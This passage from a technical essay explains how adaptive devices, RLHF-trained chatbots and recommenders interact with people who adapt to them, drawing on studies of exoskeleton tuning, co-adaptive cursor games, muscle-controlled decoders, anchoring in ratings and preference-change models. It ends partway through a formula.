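Engineers describe an adapting person with a state-space model, which follows a hidden state of the person as well as the response that sensors record. With zₜ for the wearer's state, xₜ for the device's setting and uₜ for the response, as before, a simple version is

uₜ = zₜ + d·xₜ

zₜ₊₁ = b·zₜ + c·uₜ

The sensitivity d determines how strongly a setting changes the response immediately. The retention b is the share of the state that carries over to the next step. The number c determines how much the latest movement alters the next one, and a negative c means the person corrects against the latest movement.

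Suppose a device pushes to make someone's steps more forceful than usual, and u is the extra force. Let d = 1, b = 0.9 and c = −0.2, and start the state at 0. When u is 1, the first response is 0 + 1 = 1. The state then becomes 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2, so the same u next produces a response of only −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. To keep the response at 1, the device would have to raise u to 1.2.

| Step | Response if the setting stays at 1 | Setting needed to keep the response at 1 |
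|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.54 |
| Eventually | 0.33 | 3.00 |

If the researchers keep the setting at 1 for four steps and then switch the device off, the next response is about −0.51. The person steps less forcefully than before the experiment because they are still correcting for a push that has stopped. Researchers look for such aftereffects as a sign that the person has changed.

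In the last column, this wearer's right setting at step 4 is 1.54 only because the device kept adjusting toward the right setting at steps 1 to 3. If the device had stayed off, the state would still be 0 and the right setting would still be 1.

### Optimizers that forget

Bayesian optimization is a popular way of tuning devices because it needs few trials. After each trial, the algorithm updates its prediction of the person's response to every possible setting, along with a margin of error, which is smaller near settings the person has already tried. The algorithm then picks a setting that either is predicted to work well or is uncertain enough to be worth checking.

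The predictions rest on a formula, called a kernel, for how similar two trials are. A common choice for settings x and x′ is

similarity = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Nothing in the formula refers to time. If a wearer responds differently to the same setting an hour later, ordinary Bayesian optimization treats the difference as noise and averages the two responses.

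The dynamic version multiplies the similarity by a second factor for the time between the trials:

(1 − a)^|t − t′|

With a = 0.1, an answer from five steps ago keeps 59% of its weight and one from 20 steps ago keeps about 12%. With a = 0, nothing fades and the formula is the ordinary one again. (Strictly, the factor shrinks the similarity; how much an old answer affects a prediction also depends on what other answers are available.)

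The idea comes from *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher, 2016). They modeled the true response curve at each step as a mixture of the previous curve and a small amount of a new random one. In their version the exponent is half as large, so a 20-step-old answer keeps 35% of its weight at the same rate. Gradual forgetting did better in their tests than an algorithm that discards its past data at regular intervals. They also proved that any algorithm in this setting has an expected shortfall per step at least proportional to the rate at which the curve changes, so even the best one can't fully keep up with a person who keeps changing.

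In *Using Dynamic Bayesian Optimization to Induce Desired Effects*, Kim, Chishty and Sergi (2024) used simulations to test whether forgetting helps when the change comes from motor learning. In the first test, the best setting moved on a fixed schedule, whatever the optimizers did. In the second, the optimizers were tested on six simulated people, using a fuller version of the state-space model in which a person's ordinary movement also shifts towards recent movements. The optimizers received only the responses and had 200 steps to bring them to a target of 1.

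On the fixed schedule, with a simulated person who learned fast and responded more and more strongly, dynamic Bayesian optimization estimated the best setting more accurately than the ordinary version in 90% of steps after step 12. With a person who learned fast but responded less and less, it did better in every step after step 44. With slow learners, it was consistently better only after about 150 steps, and with a person who did not learn at all, the two versions did equally well. The ordinary version got worse over time with fast learners because it stayed near settings that had worked early on.

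But the dynamic version kept experimenting, so it did not always use the setting it estimated to be best. With the fast learners, the settings it applied were better most of the time only after about 150 trials, which would take five hours of walking at two minutes a trial. Kim and colleagues point out that energy-based tuning can already achieve useful savings in 20 trials, too few for forgetting to help. They recommend the dynamic version for signals that sensors can measure faster.

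An optimizer that varies its settings more to follow a person's learning could also slow that learning down. The simulation leaves this out, because the people in it learned in the same way however erratic the settings were. But the real wearers whose tuning was restarted every day experienced the most variable patterns and ended with the smallest savings.

Another approach is to finish tuning before the person has changed much. Liao, Streli and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, built an optimizer that carries knowledge from one user to the next. Twelve people typed phrases on a keyboard floating in virtual reality while the optimizer adjusted its size and distance. The first participant had to sit through six random keyboards, but from the fourth participant on there were none. Added up over all trials, the shortfall from each person's best speed was 343 words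 per minute, compared with 634 for ordinary Bayesian optimization and 449 when people chose their own keyboard. (The difference from choosing one's own was not statistically reliable.)

This method assumes that each user stays the same. For users who learn or tire, Liao and colleagues suggest treating a sharp change in performance as a signal to start again, as if with a new user. In *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026) note that changing a keyboard forces people to relearn how to type. They therefore trained the optimizer on simulated typists first, so that it could find a good layout early and then stop changing it. In a test with 12 people, it beat one rival method on the second and third phrases and another on the third, but by the sixth phrase all three performed equally well.

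Neither keyboard study shows how much the typists learned. Both report the best result so far at each step, which can never go down, so the curve would rise even if no typist had improved.

### Separating the body from the preference

Forgetting treats every old answer alike, but parts of an old answer may still be valid. A wearer who now prefers a stronger push may still want the same thing, such as easy walking, but need a different setting to get it. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, allow for this by learning two functions at once.

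The forward model predicts how a setting will affect the wearer, for example their energy use or fatigue. The inverse model estimates from the wearer's choices how much those outcomes matter to them. In each round the device runs a new setting, sensors measure the outcomes, and the wearer says whether the new setting was better or worse than the previous one. The inverse model uses the same kind of formula as Bradley-Terry, but it scores outcomes instead of settings. After the last round, the algorithm chooses the setting whose predicted outcomes score highest.

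The forward model discounts older measurements, at a rate that depends on how fast the wearer seems to be adapting. The inverse model keeps all the wearer's choices at full weight, on the assumption that what the wearer values stays fixed. The method therefore treats all adaptation as a change in the wearer's body, not in their preferences.

This would give a checkable explanation of the rising torque in the blank-grid study. If strong torque tired new users and later stopped tiring them, a fixed dislike of fatigue would explain why their choices changed. If their choices changed while the measured outcomes stayed the same, skill alone would not explain the change, though an outcome that nobody measured could produce the same pattern. For example, if new users avoid strong torque because they are afraid of falling, and the sensors record only energy use, the fading of that fear will look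 like a change in taste.

Park and Collins tested the method only on simulated users, mostly with eight outcomes each. They counted the comparisons needed to predict 90% of a user's choices correctly, on a test set that included many close calls. Choosing the settings at random took 958 comparisons. A standard method, which picks the question expected to reveal most about the user's values, took 563. Their own method took 413, because it also picked settings that would improve the forward model. At two minutes each, 413 comparisons would take almost 14 hours. Leaving out the closest calls reduced the number to about 50, or an hour and 40 minutes.

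When the simulated users' bodies adapted, forgetting made the forward model modestly more accurate late in training. Leaving out an outcome that mattered to users did much more damage than including one that didn't matter. The simulated users' values never changed, so the tests did not measure how the method would respond to a person whose tastes changed.

### Discounting old comparisons

Language-model developers can forget in the same way. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimization, a training method that adjusts the chatbot directly to raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. The usual version counts a comparison from last year as heavily as one from yesterday. Theirs lets the Bradley-Terry scores change over time and multiplies each comparison's contribution to training by

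γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is when the rater made the comparison and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a comparison from the latest step counts in full and one from 20 steps earlier counts for 12%, just as in the exoskeleton example. If Anthropic had applied this to its five weekly rounds of comparisons, with one step per week, the first round would have counted for 66% as much as the last.

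Son and colleagues tested their method on data constructed so that preferences changed over time. In some tests, they labelled older comparisons with one reward model and newer ones with another, switching either suddenly or gradually. In others, they used the opinions of different groups of people. Their method clearly outperformed the usual one when the labels drifted and matched it when they did not. As with the simulated wearers, no person changed during these experiments, so the results show that discounting works for this kind of drift, but not that real raters drift this way.

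Discounting older comparisons helps when raters have become better judges, but it underuses comparisons that are still valid when only the chatbot's replies have changed. If the raters have grown tired, it gives the most weight to the worst data. If their underlying preferences have changed, it favors the later ones. Son and colleagues make this choice openly, treating present preferences as the most important.

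### Following a change without explaining it

In all these methods, the weight of an old answer depends on its age and not on what the learner has done to the person since. Bogunovic and colleagues model each change as a random draw, independent of the settings the algorithm has tried. Son and colleagues attribute drift to outside causes such as new information and cultural trends.

The methods can still follow a change that has a different cause. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the best setting moved on a schedule in one test and because of the optimizer's own settings in the other. The dynamic version followed both changes without any information about their cause. This is useful to an engineer who wants the device to keep working, but it also means that successful tracking is no evidence that the change came from outside.

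In the state-space example, the device raises its setting from 1 towards 3 to keep the wearer's response at 1. A good tracker would correctly estimate at each stage that the wearer now needs a stronger push. It would produce the same estimates for a wearer whose needs had trebled because of an injury, so the estimates alone would not show whether the device had caused the change. The setting levels off at 3 because retention, b, is below 1; if b were 1, the setting would keep rising indefinitely.

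This may do little harm with a leg brace, because the wearer and the engineer both want easier walking and can check whether they are getting it. It matters more when the only evidence of the learner's success is answers it has helped to change. A recommender that discounts old clicks will adapt to a taste it created as quickly as to one the user picked up from friends. Restarting the algorithm makes this worse, because doing so erases its record of what the person was like before. A developer who wants to penalise a learner for changing people needs to estimate how those people would have answered without it, and the age of their answers is not enough to do that.

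## Where two learners in one loop settle

When a person adapts to a device while an algorithm is tuning it, the best setting isn't fixed. It depends on how the person will respond, and the person's best response depends on what the device will do next. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor have the same problem, because stepping aside works only if they choose different sides.

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on both parties' choices, whether or not they are rivals. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither party has a reason to change. Two parties with fixed goals can have several equilibria, depending on how each assumes the other will react. To predict where a person and a learning machine will settle, an engineer therefore needs to know how each learns as well as what each is trying to achieve.

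### One game, four places to settle

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, built a game small enough to solve by hand. A person moves a cursor to a position h, where −1 is the left edge of the window and 1 the right edge. A machine picks a number m. Both numbers affect both costs:

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

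machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person sees a bar that grows with their cost and is told to keep it as small as possible, but they don't see the formulas or m. The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, while the machine's is zero when both numbers are 0. Each party controls only one number, so neither can choose the point where its own cost is zero.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither party can lower its cost by changing its own number while the other number stays put. With m fixed, the person's cost is lowest where its slope in h is zero:

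h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0, so h = m/3 − 2/15

With h fixed, the machine's cost is lowest when m = h, so its best response is to copy the person. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2.

A Stackelberg equilibrium has a leader, who chooses while taking the follower's response into account. Suppose the person leads and the machine always copies. The person then effectively chooses both numbers. Putting m = h into the person's cost gives

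(2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125

which is lowest where (4/5)h = 4/25, at h = 0.2. The person's goal is the same as before, but the best position has moved from −0.2 to 0.2.

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the machine leads by committing to a rule, such as m = L × h, and the person chooses the best h under that rule. The machine wants both numbers to be 0, so it needs a slope L that makes 0 the person's best choice. Starting from 0, moving h to the right raises the person's cost at a rate of 2/15, but under the rule it also raises m, which lowers the person's cost at a rate of L × 22/75. The two effects cancel when

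L = (2/15) / (22/75) = 5/11 ≈ 0.45

The person then does best by staying at 0. Committing to a rule gives the machine much more power than committing to a number. With these costs, the best single number it could commit to is −0.08. The person would respond with −0.16, leaving the machine with a cost of 0.016.

A fourth possibility is that each party's estimate of how the other reacts, called a conjecture, is correct. Economists call the result a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. In this game, the machine's rule then has a slope of about 1.35.

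| Where play settles | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leading | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The costs in the table follow from the two formulas. They show that a machine can steer a person to the point where the machine's cost is lowest and still leave the person better off than at the Nash equilibrium, though worse off than if the person had led.

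### Three ways for the machine to learn

Chasnov and colleagues recruited 20 people online for each of three experiments and paid them a flat $2. The task looked the same in all three, and only how the machine learned differed.

In the first experiment, the machine moved its number part of the way towards the person's position 60 times a second:

new m = (1 − α) × old m + α × h

The researchers tried seven values of α, from 0 to 1, in random order, with two 40-second trials for each. They sometimes mirrored the controls so that people couldn't memorise a good spot. At α = 1, the machine copied the person immediately. At α = 0.003, it took more than five seconds to close most of a gap, and at α = 0 it stayed at −0.2.

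People's typical position was close to −0.2 with the motionless machine and close to 0.2 with the fastest one, because moving the cursor gave them different information. If m stays still, the bar shows the effect of h alone, and following the bar leads to the Nash equilibrium. If m follows instantly, the bar shows the combined effect of both numbers. People then act as leaders without knowing that anything is following them, and they end up with a lower cost. The result with the motionless machine is modest, because the experimenters had set the machine's half of the Nash equilibrium by hand and people had only to find their own half.

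In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to it. It ran pairs of 20-second trials under rules that differed only by a constant, m = L × h and m = L × h + δ. Dividing the change in the person's typical position by the change in m gave an estimate, s, of the person's reaction. The machine then adopted the best rule for that reaction:

new L = (1 − 2s) / (1 − s)

In theory, a person facing L = 1 has s = −0.2, so the new slope is 1.4 / 1.2, or about 1.17. People react differently to the new rule, so the machine estimates s again. The predicted slopes then rise to 1.26 and 1.30, and approach 1.35.

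After ten rounds, the slopes for both people and machine were statistically indistinguishable from the consistent-conjectures equilibrium. People's positions fell short of it, having moved about two-thirds of the way from 0.2 to the equilibrium, judging by the published effect sizes. The change left the person better off and the machine worse off, even though the machine had estimated the person's reactions accurately. It treated each estimated reaction as fixed when choosing a new rule, but the new rule then changed the reaction.

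The machine in the third experiment had no model of the person and never estimated what people wanted. It ran pairs of trials with slightly different slopes, compared its own cost in the two, and moved the slope toward the one with the lower cost. Over ten rounds, this brought people's typical position from about 0.2 to near 0, where the machine's cost is lowest. To do this, the machine needed only to try different slopes and measure its own cost. Meanwhile, people kept the bar about as low as each rule allowed.

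The final positions and the machine's final cost did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but this is weak evidence that they reached it. The remaining gap in position was about 0.7 standard deviations, and the slope was still measurably different from 5/11. The published statistics for this experiment are also more consistent with ten data points than the stated 20, and a smaller sample makes a real gap harder to detect. The direction of movement is well supported, because Chasnov and colleagues found the same pattern when they started from a different slope, when they moved the machine's optimum around a small grid, and when they used costs with a different shape.

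In all three experiments, the researchers assigned each person a fixed cost function, so the machine steered people's actions without changing what they were trying to achieve. The researchers didn't measure whether the participants' own tastes changed. Of the four explanations for a changed answer, a change in the items comes closest, because the same cursor position now had different consequences. A log of positions alone would show people drifting from 0.2 to 0 over ten rounds, and an analyst who didn't know the machine's rule was changing could easily mistake that drift for a change in preference.

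### A cursor controlled by the forearm

Real interfaces are less controlled, because nobody can assign a person's full cost function. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) had 14 people steer a cursor with their forearm muscles. A patch of 64 electrodes picked up the muscles' electrical activity, and a program called a decoder converted it into cursor movement. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the research.

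Participants tried to keep the cursor on a target that wandered unpredictably around the screen for five minutes. Each completed 16 such trials. The decoder started with random settings, so at first the cursor hardly obeyed. About every 20 seconds, the program calculated which decoder would have worked best on the latest stretch of data, and blended it with the old one:

new decoder = α × old decoder + (1 − α) × latest best decoder

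Here a large α means slow learning, the opposite of its meaning in the cursor game. Each update took a quarter of its value from the latest data in the slow condition (α = 0.75) and three-quarters in the fast condition (α = 0.25).

"Best" meant a low value of

tracking error + λ × (size of the decoder's numbers)²

The second term penalizes large numbers, which make the cursor move far in response to a small muscle signal. Madduri used a low penalty (λ = 100) in half the trials and a high one (λ = 1,000) in the rest, and also varied the decoder's random starting point.

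Tracking improved during the trials without separate calibration, and the decoder's starting settings made no reliable difference to performance. The participants were also learning. In all 14, the relation between muscle activity and intended direction changed between the start and end of a trial. Errors also fell faster in the second block of trials than in the first, although the conditions were the same and the decoder started each trial from random settings.

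Tracking improved more with the slow decoder than with the fast one (p = 0.0001). In earlier pilot tests of three speeds, only the fastest hurt control. Participants also seemed to change their muscle patterns less with the fast decoder, which Madduri takes as a sign that the decoder was changing too quickly for them to match.

The penalty had no reliable effect on tracking error, but it changed how much of the work the participant and the decoder each did. A high penalty produced a decoder that responded less to each muscle signal. If a decoder halves its response, a person has to produce twice the signal to get the same cursor speed. Participants put in more effort under the high penalty, but not enough to compensate fully, so their cursors moved more slowly.

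Participants handled this trade-off differently. When the low penalty made the cursor more responsive, some relaxed and kept roughly the same speed, others kept up their effort and went faster, and the rest did some of both. Madduri suggests these differences may reflect personal preferences. That is plausible, but the groups were identified by eye among 14 people, who were never asked what they preferred.

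"Effort" here means the size of the numbers in a statistical model that predicts a participant's muscle signals from the target and the cursor, not energy use. Waggoner questions whether models of this kind can show how a person has adapted. That doubt does not apply to the cursor speeds, which come directly from the recordings. *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026) offers some further support. In its computer simulation, a user that had already learned a set of hand movements increased its muscle effort when it had to make them readable to a decoder. The size of the increase depended on how heavily the researchers weighted effort against accuracy.

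Engineers may want to shift the work in this way. Samuel Burden, a co-author of both projects, told Gillam that a rehabilitation interface could draw out muscle activity that is hard to produce when asked. With a less responsive decoder, a patient might exercise more and track the target just as well. A researcher looking only at the tracking error could not tell that the interface had changed the patient's behaviour.

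### When fast learning backfires

A short calculation shows why two fast learners can do worse than one. Suppose the cursor misses the target by some gap. In each round, the decoder corrects a share a of the gap and the person corrects a share b, each as if the other were standing still. Then

new gap = (1 − a − b) × old gap

| Decoder's share | Person's share | A gap of 10 after one, two and three rounds |
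|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −8, 6.4, −5.1 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −1, 0.1, −0.01 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −12, 14.4, −17.3 |

If one learner corrects a times the gap between them each round and the other corrects b times the gap, the gap shrinks only if a + b is between 0 and 2. When each corrects half the gap, they close it in one round, though neither would do so alone at that rate. When each corrects nearly all of it, they overshoot and swing from side to side. A decoder that corrects 1.1 times the gap works well with a person who doesn't adapt, but if the person also corrects 1.1 times the gap, the swings grow.

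Fast learning also lets in more noise. Each of the decoder's updates in the forearm experiment relied on about 20 seconds of muscle signals, which vary by chance. If w is the share taken from the latest data, and the chance errors are independent and have a variance of 1, the variance they cause in the decoder settles at

w / (2 − w)

This is 0.14 for the slow decoder (w = 0.25) and 0.60 for the fast one (w = 0.75). The fast decoder's settings would therefore vary about twice as much, in standard deviation, even if the person's underlying behaviour never changed. Madduri also mentions random fluctuations as a possible reason for the slow decoder's advantage. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the difficulty of keeping up with a changing decoder, because the fast condition made both problems worse.

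The penalty helps the person and the decoder settle. In the simplest version of Madduri's model, the person multiplies the target's distance by a number E to produce a muscle signal, and the decoder multiplies that signal by D to place the cursor. The cursor hits the target whenever D × E = 1, so 1 and 1 work as well as 2 and ½. Without a penalty, all such pairs are equally good, and noise can push the person and the decoder from one pair to another indefinitely. Penalising large values of D and E removes this freedom but leaves the cursor short of the target. With a target at distance 1 and a penalty of 0.25 on each side, the model settles at D = E = 0.87 (or at −0.87 for both), and the cursor covers 75% of the distance.

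The penalty also affects how fast the two can safely learn. If both parties step down the slope of their own costs at the same rate α, then near this equilibrium each step multiplies an error that makes D and E too large by the same amount by 1 − 3α. It multiplies an error that makes one too large and the other equally too small by 1 − α. Both errors die out only if α is below 2/3. If just one party adapts, its error is multiplied by 1 − 2α and dies out at any rate below 1. Madduri gives the limit as 1 for each party even when both adapt, but that calculation uses a penalty of 0.5, the one value at which small adjustments by one party do not affect the other's.

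Fast learning by both sides therefore helps when the gap is large, the signals are clean and the two corrections add up to about the size of the gap. It is most useful at the start, when the decoder is nearly random and any reasonable correction is an improvement. It becomes harmful later, when the gap is small and much of what the decoder corrects is noise or the person's latest correction. The safe speed also depends on the user. Madduri notes that many of the best-performing brain-controlled interfaces adapt rapidly, perhaps because their users have more practice.

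A large difference in speed can also be useful. In the cursor game, the machine that reacted instantly gave people a steady relationship to learn. A decoder that changes substantially every 20 seconds keeps changing the relationship people are trying to learn. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that fully retraining the decoder of a brain-controlled device every day disrupts people's learning, whereas occasional adjustments let them develop skill much as they would with a fixed decoder. The exoskeleton wearers whose tuning restarted every day fit the same pattern.

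Researchers disagree about how much a decoder gains by adapting. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) proves that, under its assumptions, co-adaptation cannot beat the best possible fixed decoder combined with a user who learns it perfectly. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proves that, under different assumptions, co-adaptation can beat learning with a fixed decoder. The results need not conflict, because the benefit of adapting depends on how good the fixed decoder is. Engineers rarely know the best decoder in advance, and real users do not learn perfectly, so adaptation can still be worthwhile in practice. It may work better if the decoder's updates account for how the user will change. *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* describes such an update rule and reports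 better results in simulation.

### From missed targets to ratings

The machine that adjusted its slope by trial and error steered people without any model of their wishes. A chatbot or recommender that learns from ratings or clicks could in principle do the same, since it can also keep whatever behaviour scores better. How easily it could do this depends on whether people react during the trial and error. In standard RLHF, the chatbot tries out replies on a reward model, whose scoring stays fixed until the next round of comparisons. A system that learns directly from live users is closer to the cursor game, because users can adjust to each new version while the system is still learning.

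Because Anthropic's researchers pooled each week's comparisons with all the earlier ones, the weekly phase made up less than a fifth of their helpfulness data even at the end. Pooling works like a slow learning rate. It averages out careless picks, but it would also make the chatbot slow to follow raters whose standards had changed.

The analogy does not extend to the error signal. In the forearm experiment, the target was on the screen, so both the person and the decoder could see how far the cursor had missed. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* notes that the common ways of adapting a decoder depend on knowing what movement the user intends, and may not be feasible when the goal is less clear. A rater comparing two chatbot replies has no such target, so nothing shows the rater that a pick was wrong, and the developer's only evidence of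 what the rater wanted is the pick itself.

The difference matters because a rater's standard may move toward the chatbot's output, unlike a cursor's target on a screen. Suppose a rater likes replies of 100 words and the chatbot writes 300. In each round, training closes 30% of the gap, and the rater, who is getting used to longer replies, closes another 10%. The two eventually meet at 150 words. The rater is then as satisfied with the length, and gives the same ratings, as if the chatbot had come down to 100. To detect the rater's 50-word shift, the developer would need to know what length the rater preferred before training.

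## How recommenders shape the tastes they measure

A rater who gets used to long replies may end up preferring them, and the chatbot's developer may never notice. Recommenders can change their users' tastes in the same way, but a user might click more and more on one kind of film for two other reasons. Users can react only to what the system shows them, so their clicks can become concentrated on one kind of film even if their tastes stay the same. They may also choose what to click in order to influence what the system recommends later.

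### Fixed tastes, changed behaviour

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated users whose tastes never change. They use "algorithmic confounding" to describe data that mix what users like with what the system showed them.

Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. Each item had a fixed value to each user, who knew about 98% of that value in advance. At each step, a user picked the item with the highest

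known value × position^(−0.8)

where position 1 is the top of the list. The second factor is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the next and 0.16 for the tenth. A user therefore picks the tenth item over the first only if it is more than six times as valuable to them. The researchers chose this formula to match the way clicks fall off down a real list.

The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender, along with a random list and an ideal list that ranked items by their true value to each user. In one version, each recommender learned once, after 50 steps, and in the other it retrained at every step on all the data so far. They measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen.

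When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal list, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, the difference kept growing, and users got no extra value. An item that got a few early clicks moved up the list, where it got more clicks, and the recommenders were then retrained on those clicks as if they reflected users' tastes. The users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

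The simulated users' tastes could not change, so growing similarity among real users is not enough to show that their tastes have changed. Developers can partly correct for this distortion. If a site shows thrillers 900 times and gets 90 clicks, and shows documentaries 100 times and gets 20, thrillers get more clicks in total, but documentaries get twice as many per showing. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data to correct for this could make users' choices less alike and more valuable to them. But weighting can't reveal how users would have reacted to something the system never showed them, and it doesn't help if the 900 thrillers have made users fonder of thrillers.

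In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that this second problem is likely, because people often do something first and come to prefer it later.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

A recommender shows users its predictions as well as its items. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments on users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. In one experiment, people re-rated films, sometimes next to a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating. Their ratings were consistent when no prediction was shown, but tended to move towards a prediction when there was one. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, some people even switched from a negative rating to a positive one or vice versa. Users were less satisfied with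 a system that gave inaccurate predictions, so the manipulation did not go entirely unnoticed.

These people were recalling films they had seen some time ago. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether a displayed rating also affects how people judge something they have just watched or read. In the first study, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known comedy. The researchers told some that their predicted rating was 1.5 out of 5, and others that it was 4.5. The second study used a real recommender and shifted its predictions up or down by 1.5 points. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers shifted the predicted ratings by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

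| Study | Average rating, low number shown | Average rating, high number shown | Movement per point shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| TV shows, real recommender | 0.12 below prediction | 0.40 above prediction | 0.17 |
| Jokes, largest shifts | 0.53 below prediction | 0.53 above prediction | 0.35 |

The comedy study also tested when the number had its effect. Some viewers saw it only after the episode, too late to change how much they enjoyed watching. Their ratings still differed by 0.55 points, not reliably less than the 0.70 for people who saw it beforehand. The number therefore seems to have affected how people answered more than what they felt while watching. When the researchers described the system as an early version making a tentative guess, the difference fell to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically reliable, so people were also considering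 how much they trusted the source.

These results do not show that people's tastes changed, since the researchers did not test whether people later chose different programmes. But the shift in ratings distorts what the system learns. Suppose a viewer's rating always moves 35% of the way towards the displayed prediction, as in the joke study. A prediction that is one point too high will then look only 0.65 points too high. The system appears more accurate than it is, and its next round of training corrects only part of the error.

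### Three theories of how taste moves

Psychologists have found that repeated exposure can increase or decrease how much people like something. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each extra viewing raised their rating of a shape's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, people's happiness with a song dropped 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

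Curmei and colleagues turned three psychological effects into equations. They represent a user's taste as a list of numbers, π, with one number for each feature an item might have, and each item as a similar list, v.

**Mere exposure** makes people like what they encounter often:

new π = π + γ(v − π)

Suppose there is a single feature, the user's taste is 0.2, the item is at 1, and γ = 0.1. Showing the item once moves the taste to 0.28, whether or not the user enjoyed the item.

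In **hedonic adaptation**, pleasure or disappointment fades over time. The equation is the same, except that the user's baseline replaces v, so taste drifts back to that baseline whatever the system recommends.

Operant conditioning moves people towards things that turn out better than expected and away from things that turn out worse. The expectation is an average of past ratings, with recent ones counting most.

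The researchers then simulated how such users would respond to different recommenders. Under mere exposure, a system that always picked the item with the highest predicted score drew the user's taste to a single item, which it then recommended over and over. Random recommendations kept the user's taste near neutral.

In the operant conditioning model, the user's interest moved in cycles. The user liked the recommended items more and more until expectations caught up. A small disappointment then reduced interest almost to zero, and it grew again in another direction. The researchers knew of no such cycle in the psychological literature and suggested that their equation might be wrong. They did not test any of the models on a working recommender.

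Another simulation casts doubt on using the variety of what users consume as a safeguard. Developers often track variety alongside engagement because they expect a harmful recommender to narrow users' choices. For users with fixed tastes, a well-known selection rule gives the best possible trade-off between variety and engagement. Curmei and colleagues beat that rule on both measures with a recommender that offered only items in the direction the user's taste had last moved. The users consumed a wider variety because the recommender kept shifting their tastes.

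### Users who teach the system

Users may also change what they click without changing what they enjoy. A listener might skip a guilty pleasure to avoid a week of similar songs, or a viewer might click "like" on a dull video to support its maker. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to test whether people do this. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657.

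Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. The player chose songs at random, so participants' behaviour could not affect which songs came next. The researchers varied only the instructions. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, they told some that the system would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

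People liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs if they had been told that likes mattered, and 6.4 if they had been told that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have used the session to give the system information, even though that meant listening to less music.

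Because the researchers assigned instructions at random and drew songs from the same pool, these differences came from how participants answered, not from their tastes or the songs. Some may have answered to please the experimenters, but people who expected recommendations also used the pause, restart and fast-forward controls more, although no instruction had mentioned those controls.

One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people use likes to get better recommendations, information about likes should most affect people who expect recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The researchers suggest that participants may have carried over habits from Spotify. Participants may instead have taken "pays more attention to likes" as a request for more likes.

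In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did such things on real platforms. Some used private browsing windows or kept separate accounts for different moods. This matters to developers because a listener who skips a guilty pleasure misreports how much they enjoy the song while accurately reporting what they want to hear next week. If the platform later counts listening time instead of skips, the same listener will express that wish in another way, and the old data will no longer mean what they did.

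### A small model of amplification

A model with a single number can show how strongly a recommender might amplify a taste. Let x be the log-odds that a user picks style A over style B when both are on offer, which means the natural logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B. An x of 0 is an even chance, and an x of 0.1 is a 52.5% chance of A. In each round,

new x = 0.9x + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (2p − 1)

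p = 1 / (1 + exp(−bx))

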